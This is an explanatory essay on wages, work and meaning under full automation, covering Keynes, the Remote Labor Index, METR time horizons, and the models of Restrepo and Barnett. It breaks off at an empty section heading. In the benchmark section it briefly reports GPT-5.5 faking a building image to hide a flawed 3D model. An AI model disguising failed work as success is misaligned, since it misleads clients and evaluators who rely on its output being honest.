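# Work after full automation, and whether humans would wither in the care of a superhuman AI

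## What full automation means, and four questions about work

Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task at least as well as people can. No economy has reached it, and people disagree about what humans would do if one did. Some, such as Elon Musk, expect human work to end or at least become optional. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a more limited, shorter-term forecast that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Economists such as Pascual Restrepo expect people to keep working, for wages that make up a shrinking share of a much larger economy.

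Others worry less about jobs than about what a life without them does to people. The Commonplace magazine essay *Work Will Always Matter* quotes the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who says a society with no practical need to work "would be hell". He thinks that people want to be useful, and that without the chance they would fill their hours with drink, games and entertainment. A related fear, named after the film *WALL-E* (2008), is that people would be comfortable but helpless, like the film's spaceship passengers, who have robots to wait on them and can barely stand up.

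Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

### What machines can do, and what people hand to them

A task is a single piece of work, such as reading an X-ray or telling a patient what it shows. A job is a set of tasks. A machine that reads X-rays well takes over one of a radiologist's many tasks, which changes the job without necessarily ending it. So the share of tasks that machines can do is not a direct measure of the share of jobs that will disappear.

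Full automation is defined by what machines can do, and their owners may still choose not to use them. Suppose a robot folds 40 shirts an hour, twice as many as a hotel's cleaner, but costs £60 an hour to buy, power and repair. Each shirt then costs £1.50 to fold by robot. The cleaner costs £12 an hour, or 60 pence a shirt, so the hotel keeps the cleaner even though the robot is faster.

By the same arithmetic, cheaper robots lower the wage an employer will pay the cleaner. An employer who cares only about cost will pay a person at most the machine's hourly cost times the ratio of the person's output to the machine's. In the hotel that ceiling is £30, well above the cleaner's wage. In *A World Without Work*, Zeitoun (2018) reports a harsher example from the French economist Gilles Saint-Paul. A person fills 20 boxes an hour beside a robot that fills 40 and costs €10 an hour, so the ceiling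 is €5. If engineers improve the robot until it fills 80 boxes, the ceiling drops to €2.50, even though the person still has a task and works as quickly as before.

Cost is only one reason to leave work to people. A law may require a human signature, or a customer may want a human barber. So full automation does not necessarily mean that nobody works.

Work can be paid, subsistence or self-chosen. Paid work is done for another person in exchange for income. Subsistence work produces food, shelter or goods for one's own household instead of for sale. Self-chosen activity is what people do because they want to, when neither their income nor their household's supplies depend on it. The same task can be any of the three. A farm labourer picks tomatoes for wages, a smallholder picks them to feed the family in winter, and a gardener who could buy them at a nearby supermarket picks them for pleasure.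 Some work doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Someone who nurses a parent at home earns nothing and makes no goods, but would probably not call it a pastime.

### Four questions

Four questions about work after full automation have separate answers, and an argument that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

- Will there be tasks for people? That is, will anyone still hand a person something to do, at whatever price?
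- Will the tasks pay a living? Economists call the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive the subsistence wage, and nothing guarantees that the price of human work stays above it. Saint-Paul's box-filler has work and may not be able to live on it.
- Will anyone need people to do them? Someone needs a person's work if they would be worse off when that person stopped. Where a machine could step in at once and do as well, they would lose little.
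- Will the tasks be meaningful to the people who do them?

A retired accountant who makes pots in a garden shed has plenty to do, and no machine can take that away. The potter can't live on the work, because the occasional sale doesn't cover the clay. Nobody needs the pots either, since factories make good mugs cheaply. As far as mugs go, the potter already lives under something like full automation. The potter may still find the hours in the shed the most meaningful of the week, but a pension pays for the shed. Hobbies can therefore answer the question about meaning, but they don't replace lost wages.

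The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. In one of the six futures that Saint-Paul describes to Zeitoun, companies whose factories run entirely on robots keep people employed on generous salaries so that somebody can buy the products. The employees give largely irrelevant presentations and sit through long, pointless meetings. They have well-paid tasks, but nobody would miss the work apart from the salary, and probably few of them would find it worth doing.

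Whether the question about meaning arises depends on what one thinks work is for. In the standard economic model of how people choose their working hours, a person's well-being is U = f(C, L), where C is the goods and services they consume and L is their leisure. Work enters only as the hours taken from leisure to pay for consumption. It has instrumental value, meaning value for its results, and an ideal life would contain none of it. Commonplace contrasts this with an older view, which it traces to Genesis and Plato, that work also has intrinsic value, meaning it is good in itself. The model can accommodate the potter by counting pottery as leisure, but it has more trouble with a nurse who would be sorry to stop nursing even if the salary continued.

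### Keynes's forecast

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) contains both the hope that machines would free people from work and the suspicion that people would not enjoy that freedom. Keynes, a British economist, wrote it as the Great Depression set in, and told readers that their pessimism was misplaced. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was rising as well, so he expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He expected technological unemployment, which he defined as unemployment caused by finding ways to save labour faster than new uses for it, to be temporary.

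The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought economic growth could satisfy them. Relative needs are wishes to be above other people, and these may have no limit, because the standard rises with everyone's income. Keynes bet that once absolute needs were met, most people would turn their energy to other things.

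In Keynes's essay, the fifteen-hour week is closer to a remedy for idleness than to an estimate of how little work production would require, though people often repeat it as an estimate. Keynes feared "a general 'nervous breakdown'" among people whom evolution and habit had fitted for struggle, and pointed to the rich of 1930, most of whom he thought had failed badly at living without duties or ties. He expected that for a long time to come everybody would need some work to be contented. People would do more things for themselves, be glad of small tasks, and share the remaining paid work in three-hour shifts, because three hours a day would satisfy the urge to work. Keynes was thus already treating people's need to work as a separate question from whether anyone needs the work done.

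Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, splits Keynes's essay into two predictions, that productivity would rise rapidly and that the working week would become much shorter. Productivity did rise, but according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours in the developed world stopped falling in the 1980s because most of the gains went to the well-off. Keynes had also assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, but both occurred. With four years left in the century his forecast covered, a fifteen-hour week is still far off.

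The failure of Keynes's forecast is a good reason to distrust anyone who reasons straight from rising productivity to idleness. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because nearly every machine still needed a worker when the forecast failed. Saint-Paul points out that industrial-era machines made workers more productive, so firms could hire them and pay them more. A machine that needs no worker competes with workers instead.

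### Where automation stands in late 2026

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*, the most direct test of whether AI can do whole pieces of paid work. They bought past projects from professional freelancers, in fields from architecture to video production, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. The final set has 240 projects, which took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compared each AI result with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

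In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. About eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a top score of 16.1 per cent. In November 2026 the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a top score of 41.3 per cent, about twice that of the next model listed.

Human judging matters here because AI judges tested for the index were far too generous, overrating GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building when its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry.

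Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a measure, "autoflation", that is relevant to the hotel's choice between robot and cleaner. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if a client always picks the cheapest method that works. Where the AI fails, its cost is treated as infinite, so the client pays the human price. The automation rate measures only what machines can do, regardless of cost.

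Even a score of 100 per cent would fall well short of full automation, because the researchers left out physical work and any project that requires dealing with other people. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and a senior author of the index, told Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, that people and AI working together would at first outperform either alone. He said that AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess.

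A second measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

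METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any three-day job. The test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a colleague who knows it. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and AI agents do worse on such work.

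In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than the METR chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These results are evidence against treating benchmarks as forecasts for whole occupations. They are compatible with very fast progress on separate tasks, which the Remote Labor Index also records.

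The effect on employment is less clear. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the total number of workers had not discernibly fallen. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

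OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, and other work could be disappearing even as AI projects grow. Together, the studies fit a labour market in which some young people find it harder to get a first job. None of them shows the general unemployment that Amodei forecast, though the five years he gave have not passed.

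All these figures describe economies in which machines do a growing share of the work but people still do most of it. Nobody has observed full automation, so claims about it must rest on economic models or on partial comparisons, such as with people who already live without needing a wage. These comparisons can mislead, because a lottery winner who stops working still lives in a society where most other adults have jobs.

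## How wages are set when machines can do every task

Employers could still hire people under full automation, but machines would limit wages. Most economic accounts of that limit begin with comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than anyone else by doing it, even if someone else does it better.

### The barber and the AI

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or give 10 haircuts in an hour, and a person can write one report or give one haircut. The AI is faster at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to give one haircut, while the person could write only one. So the person should cut hair. If a town wants one haircut this hour, it also gets 100 reports when the person gives the haircut, but only 91 when the AI does, 90 from the AI and one from the person.

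The AI can do the person's hour of work in six minutes. If an AI-hour costs £50, a customer who cares only about price will therefore pay the person at most £5 an hour. Saint-Paul's box-filler faced the same kind of ceiling. The barber earns the full £5 only if the town wants more haircuts than its people can give, so that AIs give the rest. If people can give all the haircuts, they compete for customers, and the wage can fall as far as 50p, the price of the one report each could write in that hour instead. The barber can use comparative advantage to choose a job, but the pay could be anywhere from 50p to £5 an hour.

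The value of the barber's pay depends on what the barber buys. Suppose that before the AI arrived an hour's work paid £20, a report cost £20, and a small plot of land rented for £10 a day. An hour's pay bought one report or two days on the plot. Now the barber earns £5 an hour and a report costs 50p, so an hour's pay buys ten reports but only half a day on the plot, or less if the owners of data centres bid up the rent. If the cost of an AI-hour then falls to £10, the barber's pay falls to £1, which still buys ten reports but only a tenth of a day on the plot. Machines make reports cheaper, but they can't do the same for things in fixed supply, such as the land people need to grow food.

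Noah Smith, an economics writer, makes the optimistic case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the human sees the patient. The argument works only if something limits AI without limiting people, and Smith thinks compute does, since human brains don't run on it. He also argues that making AI more plentiful can't undo the result, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. He imagines people in that society happily paying $300 for a haircut.

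In the barber's town, a haircut would sell for £300 only if the price of an AI-hour rose from £50 to £3,000. Smith's optimism therefore depends on compute becoming more valuable as it becomes more plentiful, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI described Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, as a halving in the value of computation every 18 months. Patel pointed out that an H100 AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. He thinks that is because better AI models make each chip more useful.

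Hiring a person also has costs beyond the wage. Patel expects firms to organise production around AIs that work thousands of times faster than people and exchange information in forms people can't read. If briefing and checking a barber costs £6 an hour, and the machine caps the value of the barber's work at £5, nobody will hire the barber at any wage. Trammell agrees that people would be hard to fit in, and adds that one slow or unreliable human step can lower the quality of the whole product. The textbook version of comparative advantage ignores such costs, so it doesn't guarantee people even badly paid work.

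### Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning from a town to a whole economy. (He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is 5, ten units of compute do as much as two people.

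Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the state in which α is finite for every kind of work, though α can be very large. He answers the objection that patients want a human therapist by assuming that enough compute would make up for the missing human touch. Some customers, however, might refuse a machine at any price. He also assumes that the economy's total compute grows without limit.

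Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, so either the amount of that work or its value must also grow without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

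Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people grew food, their limited number would limit the food supply, while the supply of everything made with compute kept growing. Food would become so valuable compared with other goods that owners of compute would gain by using some of it for farming. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. In the two-country trade example of David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the principle, only one country has to specialise, and a country much larger than its partner ends up making both goods. Likewise, AIs in the barber's town would write the reports and also cut hair.

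Once compute does some of every kind of work, a person contributes the compute that they free for use elsewhere. Someone doing a task with an α of 5 frees five units, so people do best to take whichever of their tasks has the highest α. Restrepo calls that highest figure the compute-equivalent of their skill. If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the sum of the compute-equivalents of all the workers, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. In many standard models of the economy before AGI, labour and machines multiply each other's contributions, so more machines make each worker more valuable. Here the two simply add up. Each worker earns A times their own compute-equivalent, and extra compute doesn't raise that.

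In an economy with 100 workers, each worth one unit of compute, and with A equal to 1, output is 200 when Q is 100. The workers earn 100 between them, which is 50 per cent of all income. After fewer than seven doublings of compute, Q is 9,900 and output is 10,000. The workers still earn 100, which is now 1 per cent of all income. No worker is poorer, but output is 50 times larger and all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

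As computing power, Q, keeps growing, the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain, 10²¹ for all of today's computers, and perhaps 10⁵⁴ for computers in the very long run. Even at 10¹⁸ each, ten billion brains would perform 10²⁸ operations a second, a negligible fraction of 10⁵⁴.

Supplementary work doesn't stop the labour share from falling. Some of it might be done only by people, but firms would automate it if the wage reached the cost of the compute needed to replace them. According to Restrepo, firms don't automate this work because so many people are available to do it that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. In terms of the four questions about work, supplementary work provides tasks, which some people may find meaningful, but not growing pay.

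Wages can rise in another version of the model, in which compute also does scientific research. This research raises a productivity term, Z, which multiplies all output. If workers still earn what they add to production, their wages rise with Z. Income from compute rises faster because the amount of compute is growing too, so labour's share of income still goes to zero.

Wages have risen before while the labour share fell. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports, from official US data, that the labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share and raise average wages. The size of the fall is disputed. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that statisticians had changed their accounting methods, and that one calculation using constant methods showed no fall.

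The past may be a poor guide to wages under full automation, because machines have so far only partly replaced people. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages and lowers the labour share when it is a moderately good substitute for workers. When it is a perfect substitute, wages fall even though output per worker keeps rising. Full automation is much closer to perfect substitution.

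### Why the average wage could rise while many workers lose

Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages are higher after AGI than before it. His proof imagines moving a representative 1 per cent of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce everything the way people did before. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that halving all the inputs halves the output, so a small copy of the old economy is as productive per head as the original. The people in the zone would therefore produce output worth the old average wage per head. If that were more than they earned outside, moving them would raise the economy's total output. But Restrepo also assumes that competitive markets already get the most output from the available people and compute, so the move cannot raise output, and the average wage outside must be at least as high as the old one.

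The proof covers only the average wage, so some people can still end up earning less. Suppose 50 surgeons earn £100 an hour and 50 cleaners earn £15, a total of £5,750 an hour. After AGI, the compute that replaces a surgeon costs £60 an hour, and the compute that replaces a cleaner costs £70, because tidying a cluttered room is hard for a machine. If each person earns what their replacement costs, the total rises to £6,500, but surgeons' pay falls by 40 per cent while cleaners' pay more than quadruples. These numbers are invented, but in Restrepo's model the losers are people whose old wage depended on a scarce skill that is cheap to reproduce.

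How suddenly workers lose out depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by technical knowledge. If engineers know how to automate a task but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. Each skill's wage changes continuously, and total wages grow throughout. If compute is plentiful but engineers don't know how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as someone finds a method, and wages move in jumps. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn large premiums, as electricians on American data-centre projects do now (Lichtenberg 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). The premium vanishes when machines take over the last task that uses the workers' skill.

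Workers replaced by machines can find other jobs and still be worse off. Imas told Patel about American telephone operators, whom automatic switching replaced between 1920 and 1940. Most found work again, but at lower pay and often with less work than they wanted.

In a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would benefit even on average. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but people today already work with computers, and many earn more because of it. The comparison therefore shows only that wages would stay above those of a world without computers, which are much lower than today's. In Restrepo's own account, total wages can drop at some points during the transition. Thompson and colleagues also cite research by David Autor and Thompson, which found that wages have tended to fall when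 automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale. Compute can't readily replace rare earth minerals, so a shortage of them could hold back growth however capable the machines were. They note that Restrepo's formula turns work directly into human welfare, which leaves out how people change what they buy as they get richer and the satisfaction that some get from working. The prediction that workers are paid what they add to output might also fail if the owners of AI gained enough political power to set other terms.

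Another of their objections is less serious for the model. Restrepo requires machines to be able to do every kind of work, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle. But they show that growth driven by compute needs only enough automated tasks for output to keep rising, so the main results could hold even if athletes are never replaced.

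Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in processor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people for them would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Both points are reasons to expect full automation later, and in the meantime people would keep work that machines could do. They also argued that some abilities might need vastly more compute, citing the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score was then 16 per cent and the human average was 62 per cent. Later AI systems have passed that human average.

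### Wages below subsistence

Long before full automation, machines could leave people with fewer and fewer tasks. Workers who lose one kind of work compete for the kinds that remain, which pushes down wages there. So far new kinds of work have appeared fast enough to prevent this. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. But new work helps people only if machines can't do it as well, and under full automation they can.

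*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise for ever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Smith, discussing the paper, explains that the collapse comes suddenly at the end. While a few tasks still need people, more machines make those people more valuable. Once machines can do the last task too, human labour is just an inferior alternative to them. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute still has other uses, but people can no longer charge extra for being the only ones who can do something.

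Whether the remaining wage would buy enough to live on depends partly on land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his no-AGI zone fails as a proof if the economy needs other scarce resources, since the people in the zone would have to compete with the machines for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from that competition. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output, which can be written as

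Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. AIs that can replace people in every task count as labour. A worker's wage is the output that one more worker would add. It falls as L grows and rises as K or T grows.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while the amount of land stays the same, the wage falls by about a fifth, because each worker, human or artificial, has less land to work with. If they grow a thousandfold, the wage halves. Doubling the level of technology would be enough to offset that halving, and Barnett thinks that AI-driven innovation could keep wages up for many years.

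He doesn't think it could do so indefinitely, because physical laws limit how efficient production can become. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, the scarcity of land and energy determines wages.

A similar process kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution. Population grew but farmland didn't, so wages sank towards subsistence. They couldn't stay below it for long, because people who couldn't afford food died and labour became scarcer. With AIs, the lowest sustainable wage would depend on the cost of running an AI, which Barnett expects to be less than the cost of keeping a person alive. AIs could go on multiplying after wages had fallen below what a person needs, and their owners could outbid farmers for land.

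Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses don't come from the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer people. He also argues that comparative advantage doesn't prevent such a fall, since it shows only that trade benefits both sides, and a trade can benefit someone who still can't afford food. The barber whose pay bought ten reports but only a tenth of a day's land was in that position.

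Barnett and Restrepo disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both expect machines to set the price of human work. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm scarcity does to wages. Barnett thinks the supply would eventually stop expanding. He is probably right over a long enough period, since no technology can provide endless land. Over a few decades, what wages can buy depends on whether food, housing and power become cheaper faster than wages fall, and neither model estimates that.

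Smith also regards land and energy as the main danger, despite his optimism about comparative advantage. Water from the Colorado River already goes mostly to agribusiness, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He doubts that AI would use up energy to the same extent, because compute is also limited by chip factories, and the cost of building one has doubled about every four years. He expects governments to step in if energy runs short, and he favours legal limits on the energy and land that data centres can use.

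### What happened to horses

People who expect human labour to lose its value often point to horses. *More than programming?* (2023) reports that the number of horses and mules in the US grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Anyone judging by past trends in 1900 might have expected that growth to continue. By 1960 about three million remained, fewer than in 1840.

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, but it didn't save them. Smith explains that although their feed became cheaper, city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them became more valuable in other uses. Once a horse's work was worth less than its keep, the owner stopped keeping it. This history supports Barnett's point about wages below subsistence.

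A common reply is that horses could only pull and carry, while people can learn new kinds of work. That was a good answer to earlier machines, but it doesn't help under full automation, where machines can do the new work too.

Unlike horses, people have no owners who decide whether to feed and breed them, and many people own land, houses or shares that become more valuable as machines produce more. People can also vote for governments that tax the owners of machines, though their votes may carry less weight once nobody needs their labour. These differences are reasons to think that people could live well without a living wage.

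Imas described to Patel a difference between horses and human workers that bears on wages. A horse was only a means to an end, so replacing it with a lorry took nothing away from the delivery. In some jobs, though, customers value the product less if a machine provides it. Imas said economists don't yet have the data to tell how many jobs are like that.

### Living on capital and transfers

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, but expect most people to be far better off anyway. They argue that people also live on dividends, rent, pensions and benefits, and that an economy with trillions of digital workers would provide far more of all these. The writers have a commercial interest in the claim, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs. They end the essay by saying that they want to bring about this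 future as soon as possible and are hiring engineers.

Barnett and colleagues' main historical example is child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work. Machines made the families richer, the children stopped working, and societies came to think of childhood as a time for school and play. Barnett and colleagues expect attitudes to adult work to change in the same way. The example shows that people can lose their place in production and live better. But the children had parents with rising wages to support them. After full automation, adults would need another source of support, either dividends from companies or benefits from governments.

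To live on dividends, people must first own assets. At a return of 5 per cent, a household that needs £20,000 a year must own £400,000. If full automation multiplied the value of all assets by ten, a household that now has £40,000 would have enough, but a household with no assets would still have none. Barnett and colleagues say that most families own some assets, such as retirement savings and houses, and that small holdings would probably be sufficient.

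That is doubtful for a large minority of Americans. Lichtenberg cites the annual letter in which Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, wrote that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets and that the richest 1 per cent of households hold more wealth than the bottom 90 per cent. The kind of asset people own also matters. A family that lives in its only house can't collect rent on it, and the companies people hold shares in today may not be the ones that end up owning the robots. Patel raised the problem with shares as an objection to schemes for giving everyone capital.

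People without assets could try to save some of their wages while they still earn them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine how long automation needs workers' savings. Those savings fund some of the investment in machines, but as automation advances, more income goes to the machines' owners, who also save. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners' savings alone can pay for further automation. Automation can bring that point closer even while it lowers total output, if it shifts enough income to the owners.

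In their model, investors may also start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they know that wages will shrink as a source of finance. Workers could still buy shares after breakaway, but investors would no longer need their money, and many workers would by then have less to invest. Saving is therefore most useful as a route to ownership early on, before wages collapse, and least useful to people who already spend everything they earn.

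The remaining option is transfers. Barnett and colleagues point out that public social spending in developed countries rose from under 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. They take the size of today's welfare programmes as evidence that the rich can't block redistribution. They calculate that if GDP grew tenfold and tax revenue grew in proportion, the US could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

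The weak step is the assumption that tax revenue would grow in proportion to GDP. The US funds Social Security, its public pension system, mostly with a tax on wages. If wages collapse, so does that revenue, however fast GDP grows, unless Congress taxes the owners of machines instead. The money would exist, but paying it out would take a political decision that past growth didn't require on that scale. A century of rising social spending is decent evidence that voters would demand the money, but weaker evidence that they would get it, because governments in that century also depended on their citizens' work.

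How the payments are made would affect how secure they are. Imas told Patel that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would leave people who can't earn anything dependent on whoever is in power. He saw an advantage in universal basic capital, which gives each person shares they own as property, though someone has to choose which shares. Trammell suggested that the government use a broad tax to buy shares and hand them out. Restrepo mentions both a universal income and treating compute as a public resource, like land, with everyone receiving part of the return.

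Barnett and colleagues' comparison with Qatar shows why the rules about who receives the money matter. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of the country's workforce, and most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. In the analogy, humanity takes the place of the citizens and machines take the place of the migrants. But citizens of a country with no AI industry or valuable resources might have no claim on anyone's machines. Barnett and colleagues call the risk of destitution small only "for citizens of high-income democracies", a group that excludes most of the world's population.

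## Craft, care and judgment that people want from people

The strongest argument that people will still earn money under full automation is that some customers want a person to do the work, even if a machine could do it just as well. For example, some people want a human barber to cut their hair.

People can value a piece of work for its result or for who did it. A factory mug holds coffee as well as a handmade one, so someone who only wants to drink coffee has no reason to pay more for the handmade mug. Someone who wants a mug shaped by a potter does. One way to separate the two kinds of value is to ask what a customer would pay for an identical result from a machine. If they would pay less, the difference is a human premium, the extra amount people pay because a person did the work.

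A human premium raises the limit that machines put on wages. In the barber's town, an AI haircut costs £5. If customers will pay £12 extra for a human barber, barbers can charge up to £17, as long as there are enough of these customers to keep all the barbers busy. Better machines don't automatically remove the £12 premium, because customers aren't paying it for a better haircut.

### Why people prefer a person

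The economist Daniel Susskind gives three kinds of reason for preferring a person to a machine: aesthetic, achievement and empathy. The aesthetic reason applies to the Sistine Chapel, where visitors admire both the ceiling and the fact that a human painted it. Achievement matters because people enjoy watching others push against human limits, so a race between two robots would probably interest them less than one between the best sprinters. Empathy matters when a dying patient wants someone to feel some of their suffering as well as treat the pain. Software can already recognise emotions, and some systems are better than people at telling a joyful smile from a polite one. But Susskind thinks that no machine has made any progress towards sharing an emotion, and that none will unless it becomes conscious.

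These reasons don't always apply together. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) found that personalised AI could earn people more credit for the images they made with it, but did not make others appreciate the images more as art.

Chess is a hard test of such preferences, because machines now play far better than people. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had wondered whether anyone would still sponsor or even play chess once the best player was a machine. He placed his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. For a time such teams could beat a computer playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against the best chess program and lost none, and it is no longer clear that a human adds anything to the team. Yet by the end of 2022, according to The New York Times, chess was more popular than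 at any time since the world championship match of 1972.

So people can go on valuing a human performance after machines have far surpassed it. But chess is unusual because people value the game itself, whereas they hire accountants to get their tax returns done. Susskind thinks many professionals who believe their clients want a human touch are confusing the way people used to solve a problem with what the clients wanted. Many shoppers who used to talk to cashiers now use automated checkouts because they only wanted the groceries.

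### How richer customers could create jobs

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people's wish for human involvement could keep a large part of the population employed. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. These include the work of artists, tailors, nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and waiters.

The argument is that falling prices for machine-made things can increase demand for human work. Suppose a household spends £70 a week on things that machines can make and £30 on human services. If the machine-made things fall to a tenth of the price, the household can buy the same amount for £7 and has £63 left. If it spends half of that on more machine-made things and half on human services, its spending on those services rises from £30 to £61.50, and employers hire more people to provide them. If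 machines took these jobs, customers would lose part of what they pay for, which is having a person do the work.

Whether this works depends on what households do with the £63. Economists measure this by income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. For food it is below 1, because people can only eat so much. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now, although farms produce much more. Workers moved to factories and later to services, and Imas expects a similar move into the relational sector.

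Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) provide Imas's main evidence about the past in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They built a model in which people's spending patterns can keep changing however rich they get, and fitted it to post-war data from 39 countries and to household spending in the US and India. Workers move between farming, manufacturing and services partly because some things become cheaper than others, and partly because people become richer and want different things. The researchers separated these two causes and found that rising income explained over 73 per cent of the movement their model predicts within countries (Imas gives the figure as over 75 per cent). They mention an earlier study of the US, by Timo Boppart, which found that the two causes were about equally important.

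This is good evidence that rich and poor people want different things, but it doesn't separate the relational sector from other services. Someone who opened a bank account in 1970 had to deal with a clerk because no machine could do the job, and may not have cared whether a person or a machine did it.

Imas also cites a US survey in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall in 2022. The gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He argues that this demand won't run out. Following the French thinker René Girard, he says people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. These desires resemble Keynes's relative needs, which may have no limit.

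### What people pay for in experiments

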